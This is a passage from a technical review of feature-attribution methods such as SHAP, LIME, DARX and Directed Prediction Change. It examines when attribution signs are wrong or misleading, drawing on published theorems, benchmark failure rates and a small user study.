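The construction in the table doesn't work for yes-or-no features, because they have no distant values to adjust. Their wrong signs come from interactions, as in the loan case.

### Why advice cannot always change smoothly

A method could give up additivity and just point each person towards a better outcome. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that such a method can't always give similar advice to similar people.

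Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs that a person at $x$ can reach and that would improve her outcome enough. She can move at most a distance $\delta$, and a utility function with a threshold $\tau$ defines "enough". An explanation $\varphi(x)$, which has one number per feature, is recourse sensitive if it points towards a member of this set whenever there is one:

$$\varphi(x)=\alpha(y-x)\quad\text{for some } \alpha>0 \text{ and } y\in T(x)$$

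Only the explanation's direction matters, so the method may give it any length. If no reachable input would help, the method may return any explanation. The second requirement is continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the input never causes an abrupt change in the explanation.

For $f(x)=x^2$, the two requirements conflict. Suppose everyone wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1:

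1. Moving left by 1 changes the output by $1-2x$, which is enough if $x\le 0.25$.
2. Moving right by 1 changes it by $1+2x$, which is enough if $x\ge -0.25$.
3. Below −0.25 only a move to the left works, so the explanation must be negative. Above 0.25 it must be positive.
4. A continuous explanation has to pass through zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. But everybody there can improve by moving either way, and zero points in neither direction.

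Fokkema and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every such definition of a sufficient improvement leads to this conflict for at least one continuous model. They expect the conflict to be common, because it arises wherever people on one side of a point must move left and those on the other side must move right.

Existing methods fail one of the two requirements. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives $2x$ in this example, which is continuous but zero at $x=0$. Counterfactual explanations always point to an improvement if one is within reach, but they can be discontinuous. If a model accepts everyone outside a circle, the direction of the nearest way out changes abruptly as a person crosses the centre.

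Fokkema and colleagues also tested a simple check for profile photographs, which accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave flat maps. Following a flat map means changing every pixel by the same amount, which leaves the contrast unchanged, but darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

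This theorem concerns which way to move a feature, whereas the direction test checks whether the present value gives a higher or lower output than every alternative. At $x=0$ every alternative raises the output, so a minus sign for the present value passes the direction test, though it doesn't show which way to move. At $x=0.1$ some changes raise the output and others lower it, so neither sign passes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to DARX, which doesn't give directions to move, and DARX's signs can appear and disappear abruptly. LINEX gives more weight to consistency and can drop a feature where the feature's effect changes direction.

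Some models allow both properties. If the goal is acceptance and the accepted inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes), as with linear classifiers, each person has a single nearest accepted input, which changes smoothly as her own input changes. There is also no conflict when increasing a single feature always helps, because everyone can be told to increase it.

For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing all the directions that would work. At $x=0$ in the example, the explanation would contain both left and right. Another possibility is to describe the input differently. For the photographs, advice to increase the contrast works for every rejected picture, even though different pixels need changing in each. If neither is possible, they would prioritize useful advice over smoothness, which is surely right for an applicant who wants a loan.

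### What must be known beforehand

These results depend on what the reader already knows about the model. In their 2025 paper on informative explanations, Günther and colleagues made this dependence explicit. They start from a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. With $E(g,x_0)$ for the explanation of model $g$ at the input $x_0$, the two remaining sets are

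$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is informative if the set of models still possible after seeing it is less complex than the set possible before. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. An explanation that rules out only a few odd models is therefore uninformative if the rest can fit random labels just as well.

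By this standard, SHAP is informative for decision trees with a known limit on their depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit any labels at other points using tiny leaves that contain none of these points. SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose parts are deep trees, even though it describes each part exactly at $x_0$. Additivity lets a reader compare several explanations, but a reader can learn almost nothing from a single explanation about a part whose output may jump anywhere.

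Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't constrain the output even a short distance away. They become informative if the reader knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope changes. Alternatively, the provider can guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same throughout a stated neighbourhood, which makes gradients informative for any differentiable model with a known limit on its steepness.

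Two other kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models, because they describe whole regions of inputs. One is a rule with no exceptions, such as "every applicant with these characteristics gets the same decision". The other is a counterfactual proven to be the nearest one, which means that every closer input gets the original decision. Ordinary software finds a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so a closer input could still get a different decision.

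The standard is useful for an auditor who wants to learn about a model from its explanations, but it can be too strict for an applicant. A counterfactual that isn't the nearest is still true, and an applicant who reaches exactly that input will get the other decision, even though the explanation may count as uninformative. In practice she will rarely match it exactly, so she has reason to ask how far her input can be from it and still get that decision.

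Informative explanations can also have wrong signs. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within the cells of a known grid, if every cell can occur. The loan table is such a grid, with four cells. The home's contribution of +0.025 rules out many other tables with the same prediction for this applicant, but its sign is still wrong.

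## How often signs are wrong and how people read them

The loan table proves that LIME and SHAP can get a sign wrong, but it is an invented case and can't show how often this happens. Albini and colleagues measured how often it happens on seven trained classifiers. Shuttle, which recommends a control mode for landing a space shuttle, and German, which predicts credit risk, are naive Bayes classifiers. California, which predicts house prices, is a naive Bayes classifier with some extra links between features. Insurance and Child are chains of Bayesian network classifiers. HELOC (home equity credit) and LC (loans from Lending Club) are chains of decision trees.

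For each classifier they took 100 inputs and calculated the share of nonzero contributions in each explanation that failed each test. These are the average failure rates for the direction test:

| Classifier | SHAP | SDA-SHAP | LIME | SDA-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 16.43% | same as SHAP | 17.14% | same as LIME |
| German | 54.56% | same as SHAP | 49.55% | same as LIME |
| California | 16.75% | same as SHAP | 16.75% | same as LIME |
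| Insurance | 78.77% | 41.77% | 93.07% | 42.56% |
| Child | 75.35% | 21.18% | 91.16% | 21.18% |
| HELOC | 94.42% | 77.88% | 97.87% | 82.09% |
| LC | 94.47% | 52.26% | 98.57% | 57.63% |

The lowest failure rate is about one contribution in six, and on the two chains of decision trees almost every LIME and SHAP contribution fails. But a failure in this table doesn't always mean the contribution has the wrong sign.

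### Failures that no choice of sign could avoid

The direction test accepts a plus sign only if the feature has its best value for the predicted outcome, and a minus sign only if it has its worst. If a feature has $k$ equally common values with different effects, the other $k-2$ values fail with either sign. The failure rate for that feature therefore can't fall below

$$\frac{k-2}{k}$$

unless the method gives some of those values a contribution of exactly zero. A method that chose every sign by tossing a coin would also be right half the time at the best and worst values, so it would fail at a rate of $(k-1)/k$:

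| Values of the feature | Lowest possible failure rate | Failure rate of random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

The rate of 54.56% for German lies between the lowest possible rates for four and five values. It may well be the lowest rate that any method could reach with the same features. In a naive Bayes classifier with two outcomes, such as good and bad credit risk, the log-odds are a sum of one term per feature:

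$$\log\frac{P(\omega\mid x)}{P(\bar\omega\mid x)}=c+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

A given change to a feature moves the probability in the same direction for every applicant, as in a logistic regression, so exact interventional SHAP can't reverse a sign. Apart from approximation error, all of SHAP's failures on the German dataset must come from mixed effects, where neither sign is right.

LIME's lower rate doesn't mean its signs were better. If LIME explained the same applicants as SHAP, its rate could only have been lower because it gave a contribution of zero to some of the features with mixed effects.

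Mixed effects probably also explain why SHAP and LIME fail at exactly the same rate on California, as do SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME on Child. A mixed effect fails whichever sign a method gives it, whereas two methods with such different formulas would be unlikely to give the same number of wrong signs.

The rate of 54.56% is a fair warning to readers, because a wrong sign misleads them even when no method could have got it right. But it is a poor measure of how well SHAP chooses between plus and minus. A comparison with random signs would have helped to separate how often readers are misled from how well SHAP chooses.

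### Contributions of features with no effect

Every contribution that fails the relevance test also fails the direction test, so subtracting the relevance failure rate from the direction failure rate gives the share of contributions whose features have an opposite or mixed effect. For SHAP on HELOC, 51.77% of contributions belong to features with no effect, and another 42.65% belong to features with an opposite or mixed effect.

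The last column below leaves out features with no effect and gives the approximate failure rate among the rest. The calculations start from the published averages:

| Classifier and method | No effect | Opposite or mixed effect | Failure rate where there is an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, SHAP | 0% | 78.77% | 79% |
| Insurance, SDA-SHAP | 0% | 41.77% | 42% |
| Insurance, LIME | 59.56% | 33.51% | 83% |
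| Insurance, SDA-LIME | 0% | 42.56% | 43% |
| Child, SHAP | 0% | 75.35% | 75% |
| Child, SDA-SHAP | 0% | 21.18% | 21% |
| Child, LIME | 63.74% | 27.42% | 76% |
| Child, SDA-LIME | 0% | 21.18% | 21% |
| HELOC, SHAP | 51.77% | 42.65% | 88% |
| HELOC, SDA-SHAP | 25.60% | 52.28% | 70% |
| HELOC, LIME | 62.21% | 35.66% | 94% |
| HELOC, SDA-LIME | 31.21% | 50.88% | 74% |
| LC, SHAP | 16.19% | 78.28% | 93% |
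| LC, SDA-SHAP | 0% | 52.26% | 52% |
| LC, LIME | 72.95% | 25.62% | 95% |
| LC, SDA-LIME | 0% | 57.63% | 58% |

In the first table, LIME fails much more often than SHAP on Insurance and Child, nearly all because of features with no effect. On features that do have an effect, the two methods fail about equally often. Many of LIME's extra failures probably come from sampling noise.

On HELOC, SHAP assigns contributions to many features that have no effect on the prediction, and noise can't explain this. A decision tree gives the same output for all values of a feature between two splits, so a feature can easily matter for one applicant and not for another. SHAP averages over both cases, as it did for the currency devaluation in the toy classifier.

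### Why following the links lowers the rate

SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME fail less often than ordinary SHAP and LIME on all four chains. But the two kinds of explanation contain different claims, so the lower failure rates don't show that following the model's links corrects signs. On Insurance, 67.07% of ordinary SHAP's direct connections between features and outcomes don't exist in the model, and on HELOC and LC none exist. SDA-SHAP replaces them with shorter links, many of which start from a variable that the classifier computed.

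The toy classifier shows that the rate of wrong signs can fall without helping a reader who cares only about the final outcome. With every feature at +, two of SHAP's four contributions fail the direction test, while only one of SDA-SHAP's five links does, so the rate drops from 50% to 20%. But the currency devaluation is still wrongly credited, and the sign for the housing market is right only because it now describes the effect on consumer confidence rather than on the final outcome.

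A developer who wants to understand each stage does benefit, because a larger share of the signs she sees are correct, but between 21% and 82% of the links in these explanations still fail.

These rates also limit how much DARX leaves out. DARX keeps links whose sign SDA-SHAP got right, reverses the sign of those with the opposite effect, and drops only those with no effect or a mixed one. On Child, it therefore keeps at least 79% of SDA-SHAP's links, averaged over the inputs. On HELOC, it could keep as few as 22%. On German, if the argument about naive Bayes holds, it drops more than half of the features that SHAP lists.

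### Scoring the slope with one change per feature

In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) propose a score that, like Altruist, treats signs as claims about a slope. They call a method local if its signs describe slopes, as the gradient's do, and baseline-oriented if its signs describe a difference from a baseline, as in SHAP and integrated gradients.

Their score starts from an older measure called Prediction Change. It replaces the features one by one with baseline values, here their averages, and records the change in the model's output $s$ at each step. With $x^{(t)}$ for the input after $t$ replacements,

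$$\mathrm{PC}_t(x)=s\bigl(x^{(t)}\bigr)-s\bigl(x^{(t-1)}\bigr)$$

The procedure runs once from the highest contribution to the lowest and once in reverse. A good explanation should produce large drops early in the first run and late in the second. The final score is the area between the two curves, with more weight on the early steps.

This measure treats local methods unfairly. Suppose income has a positive slope and an applicant earns less than average. Replacing her income with the average raises the output, so Prediction Change counts the correct plus sign as a mistake. Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects for this by multiplying each change by two signs:

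$$\mathrm{DPC}_t(x)=\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_i-b_i)\cdot\mathrm{PC}_t(x)$$

Here $a_i$ is the contribution of the feature replaced at step $t$, and $b_i$ is its baseline value. Iselborn and colleagues describe the second factor only as the direction of the perturbation, but measuring it as $x_i-b_i$ fits their rule that a correct contribution should count as a drop. For the applicant with the low income, the first sign is positive, the second is negative and the output rises, so the product is negative, as the rule requires.

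DPC checks only one alternative value per feature, whereas Altruist checks two and the direction test checks all of them. It also leaves earlier replacements in place, so after the first step it no longer tests a change to one feature alone. The original loan table shows what can happen. Take an applicant with neither a home nor a guarantor as the baseline, and use the SHAP contributions of +0.025 for the home and −0.075 for the guarantor:

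| Order | Replacement | Probability | Change | DPC | Verdict on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home first | lose the home | 0.60 to 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 | wrong |
| | then lose the guarantor | 0.70 to 0.40 | −0.30 | +0.30 | wrong |
| Guarantor first | lose the guarantor | 0.60 to 0.90 | +0.30 | −0.30 | right |
| | then lose the home | 0.90 to 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.50 | right |

In this example, the direction test always finds the home's sign wrong and the guarantor's right. Under DPC, each sign is right in some orders and wrong in others.

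### What DPC found about SHAP and gradients

Iselborn and colleagues tried the score on HELOC, a dataset of 8,290 credit records with 20 features, and on 77,227 photographs of skin lesions. For each dataset they trained a linear model and a neural network, then explained the predictions with seven methods in 4,744 configurations.

Under the older measure, DeepLiftSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) and integrated gradients did best, and the gradient did barely better than random numbers. This held even for the linear models, where the gradient is exactly the slope. Under DPC, the gradient was clearly the best method for the linear models. On HELOC, SHAP often scored below random numbers.

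That result sounds damning for SHAP, but most of it follows from the definitions. In a linear model with weight $w$ and average $b$, SHAP's contribution is $w(x-b)$, and replacing the feature changes the output by $-w(x-b)$. Multiplying the signs through gives

$$\text{gradient: } -|w|\,|x-b|\qquad\qquad \text{SHAP: } -|w|\,(x-b)$$

With the gradient, the prediction drops for every input. With SHAP, it drops if the value is above average and rises by the same amount if the value is equally far below, so the drops and rises cancel over many inputs. SHAP therefore does no better than random numbers for a reader who takes its signs as slopes, even with the simplest possible model.

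Integrated gradients allow a cleaner comparison because the method has a version in both families. Its formula multiplies an average slope by the distance from the baseline, and leaving out the distance makes the method approximately local. For the neural network on HELOC, the version with the distance did better on Prediction Change, and the version without it did better on DPC. The effect was weaker for images, where each step replaces a whole region. DPC sums the contributions and the changes over the region's pixels before taking their signs, so conflicting directions can cancel.

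The methods' scores overlapped much more for the neural networks than for the linear models. Random numbers generally scored below most methods, which suggests that all the methods contain some information about slopes. However, the scores don't measure how often signs are wrong, because they also depend on the ranking of the features and the size of each change.

### Speed and agreement with Infidelity

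Iselborn and colleagues designed DPC as a cheaper substitute for Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues (2019) that differs from the infidelity in the LINEX experiments. It adds small random amounts to some of the features and compares the change that the contributions predict with the change in the model's output. With $x'$ for the altered input and $a$ for the contributions,

$$\mathrm{Inf}(x)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl((x-x')\cdot a-(s(x)-s(x'))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

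Lower Infidelity scores are better. Because the alterations are random, Infidelity needs many of them to be reliable. On the skin images, Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model evaluations for Infidelity and 40 for DPC, which returns the same score every time. The median running time was 5,714 seconds for Infidelity and 577 for DPC, a speed-up of 9.91 times, and the mean speed-up was 8.30 times.

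Speed is useful only if the cheaper score measures the same thing. Since low Infidelity and high DPC are both good, agreement should appear as a negative rank correlation. Iselborn and colleagues treated LIME separately because it had so many configurations:

| Model | Correlation, methods other than LIME | Correlation, LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| HELOC, neural network | −0.42 | +0.70 |
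| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin images, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

On the HELOC network, LIME configurations that scored better on DPC tended to score worse on Infidelity. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to the narrow spread of the Infidelity scores and to some unusual configurations in which heavy regularisation had pushed all of LIME's coefficients close to zero. These configurations ranked last on Infidelity, but on DPC they ranked above explanations with wrong signs. The researchers prefer the DPC ranking because a user can see that an empty explanation is useless but may believe a wrong one. This preference is sensible and matches the reasoning behind DARX, but it doesn't establish which score ranked the other configurations correctly.

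As further evidence of agreement, they count the configurations that no other configuration beats on both scores. There were only 9 and 21 of these among 729 for HELOC, and 11 and 13 among 1,536 for the images. But two completely unrelated scores would also produce few. The expected number is

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx \ln n+0.58$$

which is about 7 for 729 configurations and 8 for 1,536. The counts are no smaller than chance would produce, so the correlations are the better evidence, and for LIME they are mixed.

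### Important features without a clear direction

People also use SHAP to describe a whole model. The usual summary ranks features by the average size of their contributions over many inputs, ignoring the signs. A reader may then want to add a plus or minus sign to each top feature.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, proved that importance doesn't imply any such direction. Their example has two independent features that average zero, the first with a symmetric distribution:

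$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\bigl(x_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr)+c\,x_2$$

When $a$ is large, $x_1$ is the more important feature. But high and low values of $x_1$ have the same effect, so a straight line fitted to the output has zero slope along $x_1$.

The φ-table they propose lists the most important features. Each row gives a feature's SHAP importance beside its coefficient, with a confidence interval, from a linear regression fitted to the model's output. The table also gives the regression's fidelity, the share of variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces.

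Interactions can hide a feature's direction, as curves can. In the original loan table, with all four kinds of applicant equally common, the average size of the SHAP contribution is 0.10 for the home and 0.075 for the guarantor. The regression gives the home a coefficient of +0.20 and the guarantor a coefficient of zero, before any rescaling. Yet adding a guarantor changes every applicant's probability by 0.30, raising it for those without a home and lowering it for those with one. The regression's fidelity is only 0.31, which is a reason not to apply either coefficient to a single applicant.

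In a test with artificial data, Kim and colleagues found no clear direction for 55.6% of the features that SHAP selected. They had built most of the features to lack one, however, so the figure is largely a result of their design. More useful are their results for random forests trained on seven real datasets, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Dataset | Selected features with no clear direction | Fidelity |
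|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 19% | 0.959 |
| Airfoil noise | 0% | 0.635 |
| Bike sharing | 36% | 0.398 |
| California housing | 12% | 0.796 |
| Power plant | 0% | 0.976 |
| Concrete strength | 2% | 0.611 |
| Energy efficiency | 12% | 0.930 |

A feature counts as having a clear direction if its confidence interval excludes zero. This condition is much weaker than the direction test, since increasing a feature with a clearly positive average slope can still lower the output for many inputs. For airfoil noise, every selected feature had a clear direction, but the regression left more than a third of the variation in the model's output unexplained.

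The coefficients can also be unstable. When Kim and colleagues resampled the California data and refitted the regression, the coefficients moved by an average of 65% of their overall size, compared with 1.2% for the power plant data. They also replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones and compared the coefficients from part of the data with those from the full sample. The signs agreed every time for air quality, airfoil noise and concrete strength, but only 75% of the time for California.

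These measurements concern regression models and average directions, so they can't be combined with the failure rates from Albini and colleagues. They do show that an important feature often can't be given an accurate sign, even in a summary of the whole model.

### What people expect a plus sign to mean

Whether these failures mislead anyone depends on how people read the signs. Albini and colleagues tested this with 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To screen out inattentive participants, they kept only the answers of the 40 who answered trivial questions about the screen correctly and didn't click through too quickly.

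The participants saw explanations from the Shuttle classifier, which uses six features, such as wind direction and the size of an altimeter error, to recommend a control mode. Each explanation was a DARX, drawn as a graph with green arrows marked + for positive reasons and red arrows marked − for negative ones. In one example, the classifier gave automatic control a probability of 0.979. Participants were asked how this probability would change if the altimeter error were added to the graph as a positive reason, and could answer that it would increase, decrease or stay the same, or that they didn't know.

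Each person answered six such questions. Most answers matched the hypothesis that people expect a positive reason to raise the probability and a negative one to lower it. Random answers would be very unlikely to produce this result ($p$ far below 0.001).

This supports the idea that people take the signs to show a direction. It is much weaker evidence for the direction test, because the questions were about adding an arrow to the explanation, not about changing a feature's value. Someone who correctly understands a SHAP contribution as a share of the difference from a baseline would also say that adding a positive share increases the total, so the expected answers fit both readings. The colours and the plus and minus marks may also have suggested the answers by themselves.

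A study could tell these readings apart by showing people the home's SHAP contribution of +0.025 and asking what would happen to the applicant's probability if she lost the home. People who read the sign as the effect of a change would expect the probability to fall, while those who read it as a comparison with the average applicant would have no reason to expect a fall or a rise. A second question, about the temporary contract, would show whether people take a plus sign to apply to every alternative value or only to the one they have in mind.

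Albini and colleagues also report that participants who answered more consistently were more likely to agree with the hypothesis. They measured consistency by how many of a person's six answers followed the same pattern, whether expected or unexpected. Some such link would appear even if all the participants were alike. Suppose everyone gives the expected answer 70% of the time, independently for each question. Among people with six answers of the same kind, the odds that all six are the expected ones are

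$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^6\approx 161 \text{ to } 1$$

Among people who split four to two, the odds are only about 5.4 to 1 that the four are the expected ones, so the link with consistency adds little to the main result.

The study had no group that saw LIME or SHAP explanations, so it can't show that DARX misleads people less. A difference would also have been hard to detect on Shuttle, where only about one in six of SHAP's contributions fails the direction test. DARX and SHAP would have differed far more on HELOC or LC, but lay participants would first have had to understand a chain of classifiers. Albini and colleagues chose Shuttle partly because the task is easy to follow.

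The participants also did not have to act on the explanations. Wrong signs matter when someone relies on them to decide what to change, such as a patient who works to lower a blood value. Testing this would require people to choose which feature to change and then see whether the prediction improved.
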